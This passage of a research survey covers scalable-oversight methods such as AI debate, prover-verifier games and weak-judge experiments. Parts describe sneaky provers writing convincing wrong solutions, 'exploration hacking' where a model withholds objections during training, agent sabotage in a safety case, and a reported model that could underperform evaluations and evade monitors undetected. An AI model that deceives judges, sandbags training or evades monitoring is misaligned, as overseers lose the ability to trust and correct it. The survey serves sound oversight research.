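In the drug example, another seller can now offer the fact about the control group. If the chance that the drug works is really 0.2, moving the estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 makes the expected log score worse:

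0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.05.

The model would therefore refuse to pay for the recoveries alone.

The model can make a better choice if it remembers the information it buys. Suppose the buyer can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. Sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and at the next level someone offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the model used this last fact only to choose between the other two facts and then discarded it, the buyer would eat rice. If the model remembers that boiling removes the toxins, it picks boiled legumes, the best choice.

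Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, an ideal Bayesian buyer would expect to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that bases the final decision only on purchased information. In hindsight, the buyer could always have spent less by buying only the facts that decided the question. The theorem also takes the sellers' offers as given, so it doesn't show that anyone will offer the missing context.

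### Scoring each contribution at the end

For training, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a scoring mechanism that extends market making beyond forecasts. Copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, speak in turn until none expects to gain by adding anything. The judge then looks back with all the information and rewards each copy for how much its contribution improved the judge's decision at the time, minus a deduction for the effort of producing it. Without that deduction, the rewards in the drug example are as follows.

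| What the copies say | First copy earns | Second copy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries only, and nobody adds the context | 0.31 | 0 |
| Recoveries, then the second copy adds the context | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| The first copy gives both facts | 0.04 | 0 |

The second copy gains by exposing the omission, so the first does best by giving both facts. Hubinger's arguer, by contrast, is rewarded for any movement of the forecast. In the Bali example, it earned 0.70 for the passport objection. Under the scoring used for the two copies, the same objection would lose 1.54 once the judge had heard about the expedited service.

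The rewards add up to the total improvement as the judge sees it at the end, so swaying the judge back and forth doesn't increase them. But the copies could still collude to leave the judge overconfident. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore don't fix the number of copies, so another can always join and earn a reward by correcting the rest.

They prove that in equilibrium, the first copy makes a contribution that no later copy can profitably answer, and the others stay silent. Whether an answer is profitable depends on the replies to it, the replies to those replies, and so on, as in debate. Among the contributions that no later copy can profitably answer, the first copy picks the one that seems most valuable to a judge who has heard nothing else.

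That may not be the best contribution given everything the model knows. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's counterexample, the judge initially prefers the worse of two options. One low-cost argument shows that the other option is better, and a second low-cost argument seems to refute the first. A third argument would refute the second, but producing it costs 100 and choosing correctly is worth only 1, so nobody would produce it. The first copy expects the refutation and never makes the correct argument. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't done so.

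The equilibrium result also relies on every copy having the same information. If the second copy had no information about the control group, the first could leave it out unchallenged.

### When debaters can't see each other's evidence

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, measure how much worse the judge does when the debaters know things the judge doesn't. In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity, and two economists argue the opposing sides. Of the 40 rises so far, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32 and has time to check only four examples from each economist.

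Both economists can easily find four examples, so the examples alone don't show which economist has more evidence. But one can choose among 35,960 sets of four and the other among only 70. The economist with more evidence can therefore more easily meet an arbitrary requirement, such as a preference for countries with seven-letter names.

If each economist knows which examples the other could use, the politician can announce this rule in advance:

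1. For each economist, mark about 0.45 percent of all possible sets of four at random.
2. A marked set beats an unmarked one.
3. For every pair of marked sets, a coin flip made beforehand decides which one wins.

On average, the stronger side has about 162 marked sets and the weaker side has 0.3. Even if the weaker side has one or two, the stronger side can almost certainly find a marked set that beats them all. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this kind picks the wrong economist at most 0.0035 percent of the time.

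This doesn't work if the economists can't see each other's options, because the stronger side wouldn't know which sets it had to beat. The politician can instead rank all possible submissions at random and let the higher-ranked one win. Each economist then submits their best-ranked set, and the weaker side wins with probability

70/(35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.19 percent.

That error is still small, but it is more than 50 times as large. Increasing the stronger side's advantage tenfold also reduces the error only about tenfold, whereas with common knowledge the error falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in the advantage.

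No rule can avoid this in general. Suppose the side that should win always has all m possible submissions, and the weaker side has a random n of them that its opponent can't see. The weaker side can choose a submission as if it had all m, and play it if it is available, which happens with probability n/m. In those cases the contest is even, so any rule errs at least n/(2m) of the time.

When debaters have private information, giving more evidence to the side that should win can hurt it. Suppose the other side holds one sign from rock-paper-scissors, and the side that should win holds only the sign that beats it. The ordinary rules then always pick the right winner. But if the side that should win holds all three signs and can't see its opponent's, every possible rule picks the wrong winner at least a sixth of the time.

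These rules favor the side that can submit more, which helps only if the correct side has more evidence. The judge must also know how likely each situation is and be able to verify every submission and commit to the rule. Finding a good rule may also be hard, because deciding whether an error-free one exists is NP-complete.

### Debaters who know different things

Two copies of one model with the same files have no private information, but they also have nothing to teach each other. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, treats each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a space and the standard for a good answer as one more direction. Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and let η measure how much of the standard only the other model's knowledge covers. Debate then raises the best possible score by

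√(K² + η²) − K.

If K is 0.6, the gain is zero when the models know the same things, 0.008 when η is 0.1 and 0.4 when η is 0.8. Small differences in knowledge produce very little gain because the gain at first grows with the square of η.

Young concludes that when models share their knowledge, debate does no better than having one model learn from its own criticism. This doesn't contradict the case for having copies of a model debate, because Young's formula assumes that the score is always right and that debate finds the best answer available to either model. It doesn't account for lies that an opponent could expose.

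Differences in what the debaters know may be hardest to use when they are most valuable. Suppose one debater knows which drugs a patient takes and the other knows which drugs interact. In Young's model, each can either contribute its knowledge or argue for its own side, and arguing earns a bonus. If the answer scores 1 when both contribute, 0.6 when both argue and 0 when only one contributes, they cooperate as long as the bonus is below 0.4. Above 0.4, both argue and the score stays at 0.6. A zero-sum debate rewards only winning, so it gives debaters no reason to build an answer together.

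Irving excluded one-sided knowledge from prover-estimator debate, where Bob has to know what Alice knows. In financial markets, traders pay for such private knowledge through the bid-ask spread.

### Judges who hadn't read the story

Most early experiments with language models made the judge weaker by hiding a text from them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Two debaters who had the story defended different answers before a judge who had never read it. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified. The judge could stop at any time and lost a few points for each extra round.

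The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, a difference too small to show that either method was better.

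*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, with a transcript of at most 900 words.

| Experts and judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate | Judge has the story |
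|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| AI experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| AI experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| AI experts, AI judge (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

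Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Michael and colleagues found that lying human consultants fooled judges 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at lying that judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87 percent) than the right one (74 percent).

The errors fit the theory of disclosure. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts after a human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the opponent could supply that evidence. The most common fault there, in 46 percent of wrong verdicts, was that the honest debater hadn't used the evidence well. Each percentage is based on only about 25 wrong verdicts.

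Debates also revealed less of the story than consultancies did (3.5 percent versus 5.8 percent), yet judges reached better verdicts in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could give some credit to a claim the opponent hadn't refuted, whereas a consultant had to back up everything with quotations. That credit depends on the opponent having read the story too.

### What the quotations did

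Khan and colleagues tested how much of this depended on certified quotations. They ran debates with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and let the debaters use arguments only, quotations only, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments only, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate with quotations only, so adding arguments to the quotations reduced accuracy.

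A dishonest debater can't forge a certified quotation, and a story usually contains more passages that fit the right answer than the wrong one. The honest debater therefore has more evidence to choose from, like the economist with 32 examples. In their own prose, both debaters can write whatever they like. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Even with quotation verification, AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

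Much of the measured gain therefore came from showing the judge the right passage. This is useful when the source is too long for anyone to read, such as a large codebase or the medical literature, but it doesn't help with knowledge that a model absorbed in training and can't cite.

Later work with hidden stories found that rewarding persuasion could still help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a small but significant link between a model's skill at winning and how useful its debates are to the judge. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved written debating strategies over 20 generations. One group of strategies competed to persuade the judge, while pairs in the other group cooperated to help the judge answer correctly. The persuasive strategies did at least as well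 on new questions, and their drop in accuracy from training to test questions was up to 14 percentage points smaller. In one run, however, deceptive strategies overtook the rational ones in the last two generations, so a rising win rate may not remain a sign of honesty.

### The same debate with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared nine tasks to separate disclosure from other benefits. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, everyone saw the same material. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models of varying strength judged 128 questions per task.

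| | Hidden article | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate compared with consultancy** | Better | Better |
| **Debate compared with the judge answering alone** | Better, except for the weakest judge | Slightly better for GPT-3.5; no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0; worse for the weakest judge and for a judge equal to the debaters |
| **Debate compared with giving the judge the article** | Worse | Does not apply |

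For the image questions, debate didn't differ significantly from the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues also point out that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In another experiment, the expert chose which answer to defend. With a hidden article, it chose correctly on 88 percent of questions. A lone consultant was about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Judges rejected wrong choices much more often in debates, but they also rejected more of the right ones, and on the hidden-article tasks they were more accurate overall with a consultant. Debate is better at exposing an expert's mistakes, which matters most for a training signal, but it makes judges somewhat less accurate when the expert is usually right.

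On the hidden-article tasks, even weak judges did best when they read the article themselves. If the material fits in the judge's context window, the developer should provide it rather than have debaters select from it. Cutting the debates from three turns to one made no significant difference, and Khan and colleagues also found no improvement from more rounds.

Later studies in which the judge could see everything had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found gains over consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people became more accurate after reading a debate, but most AI judges did not. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that the main benefit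 came from training the debaters against each other, which Kenton and colleagues had not tested in their comparisons.

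## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The guarantees for debate and prover-verifier games describe players at an equilibrium. If training stops anywhere else, the theorems don't apply to the resulting models.

### Learning to check a proof

Whether an equilibrium is worth finding depends on the order of play. In the best order, the verifier commits to a strategy before the problem appears. Anil and colleagues also studied whether gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, finds such equilibria.

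In their smallest game, the prover sees a bit and wants the verifier to answer 1 whatever the bit is. It can send "1" only if the bit is 1, "0" only if the bit is 0, and any of several meaningless symbols in either case. If both players learn at the same time, and the prover starts with some chance of sending each symbol, they provably reach the right protocol, in which the prover sends "1" whenever it can and the verifier answers 1 only when it sees that symbol. If the prover commits first, it learns to send only meaningless symbols. For the verifier-first games, which have the best equilibria, the proof covers only starting points already close to such an equilibrium.

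A verifier's accuracy during training is a poor test of success. The prover may have a "tell", an irrelevant feature of its messages that differs between true and false claims, and the verifier may learn to rely on it instead of checking the claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and kept optimizing the prover, or the messages themselves, to fool it. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover then accepted false claims every time. A verifier trained in the prover-verifier game, on the task of finding a coloured plus sign, was almost never fooled.

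*Neural Interactive Proofs* extends the game so that the verifier can ask questions over several rounds. If the losses measure each player's worst case over all problems, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium. This creates two difficulties for training:

- Training normally minimizes average error. A verifier that always misses the bug in one program out of 10,000 has an average error of 0.01 percent and a worst-case error of 100 percent.
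- The verifier has to allow for how the prover will respond to each change it makes. The exact calculation involves inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the prover, which is infeasible for a large model. Cheaper methods update the prover faster than the verifier, so that it stays close to its best response.

The experiments used simpler training than this theory calls for. GPT-4o models argued about whether Python programs met their specifications, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of fine-tuning, every protocol was at least modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, about 11 percent, came from the basic question-and-answer protocol and a version with two provers that can't communicate.

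Some of that advantage may have come from a flaw in the training. Each round kept only the conversations in which the verifier answered correctly. The debate judge and the lone verifier began by rejecting most programs, so most of their correct answers were rejections. Fine-tuning on those made them reject even more. Replacing some of the verifier's answers with the true label largely fixed this. The lone verifier then became much more accurate, while the interactive protocols' average accuracy changed little, though some improved and others got worse. Every protocol made fewer persistent errors on individual programs, and debate did particularly well by that measure.

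### Helpful and sneaky provers

The best-known attempt to train language models this way dates from the GPT-4 era. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training repeated these steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the provers of earlier rounds.
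2. The prover receives an instruction to be helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that it scores highly.
3. Both models return to their starting weights, and the new solutions join the verifier's training data.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. Its errors also became subtler. Early ones included obvious non sequiturs, while a later one wrongly translated a phrase from the problem into an equation. Separate attacks on a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute found no weakness after the first round, at least within 8,000 training steps.

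People given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately over the training rounds. This was the main finding, because no person had taken part in the training. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The comparison model was trained only to get the right answer. It began to solve each problem several times over, and its text eventually became almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones. But the legible prover gained only half as much accuracy, reaching about 60 percent compared with the comparison model's 80 percent or so. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the **legibility tax**.

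The training followed the equilibrium theory only loosely. The theory requires that a prover always earn more for fulfilling its role than for failing at it, however convincing the solution. A reward that met this condition worked badly in training, and the sneaky prover succeeded faster between the first and third rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, which would reveal the prover's role in the way Anil's group had warned about. The reward that worked best breaks the condition, because it penalizes any solution with a below-average score, even one that fulfils the prover's role.

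The verifier's size mattered too. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When it had equal compute, it stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. Badly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

### Separating solving from explaining

A prover may be unable to use its best methods if it has to solve a problem in text that a weak verifier can follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* divides the work between a solver and a translator. The solver first trains only for correct answers and then stays fixed. The translator rewrites each solution in checkable form and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing proofs of wrong answers.

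Under the theorem, the players are at a verifier-led equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful to the solver and the protocol is complete and sound. Completeness here covers only the problems the solver gets right, so the result holds even if the solver makes mistakes. In the proof, the verifier's loss at equilibrium must be zero because a perfect classifier would give it zero loss. If the verifier would accept some false proof, the sneaky translator would gain by sending it. If the translator ever changed the solver's answer, it would gain by restoring the original.

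The first step assumes that the verifier could be a perfect classifier, which a weak overseer is not. The theorem therefore rules out bad equilibria for a capable verifier but doesn't show that a limited one can check the translations.

In the experiment, the solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. They trained on about 16,000 grade-school problems.

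| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

By this measure the tax almost disappears, since the solver and the translated version differ by about one problem. This was nearly guaranteed, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. The translations also generally became shorter and better structured, and the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But the study did not test people, so it doesn't show how much easier the translations are for them to check.

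The single prover also lost 35 points, much more than the 20 lost in the GPT-4 experiment, so it may be a weak baseline. It had no room to reason before writing its proof, which the paper lists as another possible cause of the tax. Letting one model think privately and then write a proof might recover much of the lost accuracy without a separate translator.

### When a verifier can support soundness

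Zhang and colleagues work out what a real verifier must be able to do. A person reviews a fixed claim through a series of small checks, rejects it if any check fails and accepts it after enough passes. The guarantee depends on three numbers:

- q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly;
- c, the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly;
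- a, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer to a request.

If every mistake by the person lets a false claim through, a false claim passes one check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

A false claim passes n checks with probability at most [1 − c(1 − q)]^n, while a true claim from an honest model passes them all with probability at least (ac)^n. The first bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions. Both bounds shrink as n grows, so the limit on false acceptances sets a minimum number of checks and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum, and for some verifiers the minimum exceeds the maximum.

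In one example, a person checks a claimed product of two matrices, with the goal of accepting at most 5 percent of wrong products and at least 90 percent of right ones. Multiplying the matrices again would expose any error, but the person is assumed to do this correctly only 93.8 percent of the time, so a wrong product could get through 6.2 percent of the time, which is above the limit. A quicker test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and catches a wrong product at least half of the time. Five such tests, each carried out correctly about 99 percent of the time, meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3 percent of wrong products and at least 91 percent of right ones.

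A conference schedule with 100 requirements is much harder to check. If one requirement fails, a random check finds it 1 percent of the time. With c at 90 percent, the person needs 332 passed checks to limit false acceptances to 5 percent. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then 0.9^332, which is less than one in a trillion.

Nobody has measured q, c and a for people reviewing free-form arguments. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried a looser version with untrained language models. A prover defends an answer through a few specific subclaims, and a verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest one. The useful signal is acceptance of an answer that the prover never changed. The tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is broader and harder. The table gives the later figures from Zhang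 and colleagues. Its last column shows how many percentage points more accurate the accepted answers were than the rest.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | +42 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | +35 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | −7 |
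| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | +28 |

On the harder questions, Haiku's approval no longer indicated that an answer was correct. The confidence interval for the gap runs from −13.9 to +0.1, so the answers it approved may even have been slightly more likely to be wrong. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. Training against such a verifier would not push a prover towards correct answers. The stronger pair kept a clear gap but still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

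Calculating the gap requires knowing which answers were correct, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their later paper. Sedoc and colleagues therefore seem wrong to describe the collapse as a warning sign that needs no answer key. On questions nobody can answer, users would see only a normal-looking mix of acceptances and rejections.

### What debaters have to learn

The Stackelberg guarantee of prover-estimator debate requires Bob to keep adapting to Alice. If Alice's reward rises, the trainer can't tell from the reward alone whether she has become more truthful or Bob has fallen behind.

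In FBS debate, where honesty is a dominant strategy, Bob can be a fixed program. Alice then faces an unchanging game, so training is ordinary reinforcement learning with one learner. The remaining problem is that the training signal is weak. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a lying Alice may lose only one debate in 64. At that rate, she has a 37 percent chance of never losing in 64 debates on the same question, in which case she learns nothing from them about the lie.

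The choice of training questions also matters, because some would reward lying. If a true answer has only fragile arguments, an honest Alice loses every time because her argument fails under the rules, while an Alice who invents false but robust-looking subclaims could win up to 63 times in 64. A trainer may not know in advance which questions have this problem.

The most general result for two debaters who both learn uses **regret**, the amount by which a player's total reward falls short of what the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret near zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Standard methods for keeping regret low need computation that grows with the number of possible moves. In a debate, each possible statement is a move, so there are about 2^1,000 moves if a statement is 1,000 bits long.

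Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, assume that each player can call an oracle that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. Earlier work had shown that this isn't enough, since regret can still grow with √N. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, however, total regret over T debates is on the order of

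√(T ln N).

For 1,000-bit statements, ln N is about 693. Ignoring constants, average regret falls to 0.05 after about 280,000 debates, which is a realistic amount of training. Chen and colleagues add an algorithm that also controls a stricter kind of regret, which measures how much better a player would have done by replacing one particular move with another wherever it occurred.

Assuming a best-response oracle leaves out most of the difficulty. Finding the best response to an obfuscated argument requires finding its flaw, which no debater with limited computing power can do. The guarantee also covers the average of all the strategies used during training, but developers normally deploy the final model. In games like rock-paper-scissors, each player's current strategy can keep cycling even while the average converges.

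Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps, using GPT-3.5 debaters on 100 reading questions. They added noise to the judge's feedback and randomness to the debaters' wording. Judges were right more often with both than with neither (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence that noise helps, because the combination was the best of three variants and the experiment didn't train any model.

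Self-play training began to show results in 2024. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters on reading questions with a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred outputs more likely. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs*, this training made judges more accurate in debates but not in consultancies, and debaters made stronger use of quotations. The contrast with consultancy suggests that the gain in accuracy depends on having an opponent, not on persuasive skill alone.

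Reedi and colleagues evolved the debaters' instructions rather than their weights. In one run, a strategy's competitive rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy on new questions (r = 0.89). But the pool included a category of strategies that they had deliberately evolved to debate badly, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

Rising judge accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how far the debaters are from equilibrium. A trainer could learn more by applying the stress test from prover-verifier games, freezing one debater and training a new opponent against it. If the new opponent soon wins most debates, the frozen debater wasn't at an equilibrium.

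### Players that do not try to win

All of this assumes that training pushes each model towards its best play. A model that can detect when it is being trained might instead hold back, for example by leaving out a criticism it could have made. Researchers call this **exploration hacking** when the purpose is to influence the outcome of training.

A critic that withholds its best objection can keep training from reinforcing it, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model produces. If the critic uses that objection in one debate out of a million, a run of 100,000 debates has about a 10 percent chance of containing it at least once. Self-play makes this withholding hard to notice, because two copies of the same model each win about half of their debates whether both play as well as they can or both hold back.

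This matters for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl's 2025 sketch of one considers an AI research agent that might sabotage its work inside an AI company. It argues that the agent has become good at debate, that good play implies mostly honest answers, that the agent stays honest in deployment, and that its users can tolerate occasional errors. Theorems about equilibria support only the second claim. If the agent has been deliberately performing below its ability in training, the first claim is false and its training record is weak evidence of its honesty. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that training explored the agent's real abilities.

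Such evidence has become harder to rely on. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told the Astra model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out simulated sabotage tasks. The model was following instructions, so these results show ability rather than inclination. In OpenAI's broader evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to violate safety and security restrictions.

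The ability to underperform undetected alone weakens a safety case. A developer can't conclude that a debater is doing its best just because monitors have detected nothing wrong.

Using a fixed program as Bob leaves only one player that could hold back. If the critic has to be a model, developers could plant flaws of known difficulty and measure how many it finds, or present the same debate in different ways and compare how well it does. Both tests can fail if the model recognizes them, and comparing presentations can't detect a model that holds back equally in all of them.

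## Experiments with judges weaker than the debaters

Even if both debaters play as well as they can, the judge still has to recognize who won. The debate theorem assumes the judge can do this. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 drop that assumption and use judges less able than the debaters. These studies did not train models to debate, so the results describe how ordinary models argue when prompted, not how they would argue at an equilibrium.

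### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. One model wrote a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, decided whether to agree. Both argued for two rounds, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first model argued for its own solution without a critic. This baseline is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy because the model never has to defend an answer it would not have given.

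The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they recognize right solutions and wrong ones. If 70 percent of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70 percent but a macro-F1 of 41 percent. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in a reviewed sample for which the judge did its own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks, without and with a critic |
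|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

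Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was at most 0.7 points better at this. Every model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. Once a critic joined the debate, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped working through the problem and summarized the critic's opinion instead.

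Both conditions fit the theory, in which Bob has to find the flaw and the judge has to examine the step he points to. But both failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the baseline and halved the gain for the first Qwen pairing.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. Adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the critic contributed more than extra computation.

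However, the critic had no incentive to lie, because it could agree with a good solution and wasn't rewarded for winning. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. That is a good result with an honest critic, but it is little evidence of soundness when the critic is trying to mislead.

### Why one critique was enough

Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore recommends labelling answers with a shorter procedure that consists of one answer, one independent critique and a verdict.

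This is consistent with the theorems showing that longer debates are more powerful. A wrong program fails on some input, and a critic who has found that input can state it in one message. The judge then only has to trace the program on that input. More rounds help when the objection is too big for the judge to check, as when Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of half a list, but these tasks mostly didn't involve such objections.

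*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also states that obfuscated arguments are not a direct concern for its protocol because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. This describes the theory poorly, since the problem first appeared in debates with many rounds. A bug that the critic can't find has the same effect as an obfuscated argument on a small scale, and most of the critics' mistakes were of this kind. They endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in correct ones.

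### Advisers who compete, cooperate or never meet

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, judged every question under each method, giving 1,240 verdicts per method.

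| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge answers without help | 19.6% |
| The judge reads a five-turn debate | 49.2% |
| The judge reads separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| The judge reads a cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| No judge: always take the better model's answer | 64.6% |

Judges did far better with debate than without help, but debate did poorly compared with everything else. The comparison with unaided judges favors debate because they had to choose among all the options, whereas a debate narrows the choice to two. Guessing between two options would score 50 percent, and on average these judges did no better than that with debate.

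On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, judges were right 33 to 44 percent of the time after a debate, which is worse than a coin toss. They were right 51 to 58 percent of the time when the same models wrote their arguments without seeing each other's. Overall, debate beat separate arguments in only 4 of the 12 conditions. One would expect debate to fail this way when the judge can't evaluate the final claims.

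In the cooperative version, the two models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. It beat debate by the most when the judge was weakest, by 6.3 points on average for the first pair of models. With stronger judges, debate did better by about 3 points.

The likely reason is that cooperation hardly uses the judge. The models reached agreement on at least 96 percent of questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", neither model argues against it. Jiang and colleagues assume the models are honest, so their design gives up the protection of an opponent in exchange for better average accuracy.

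*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness when models had to spot mistakes in another model's answers. For four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that emphasizes catching every error. Debaters misread the task requirements in their own favour and called sound answers "fundamentally flawed".

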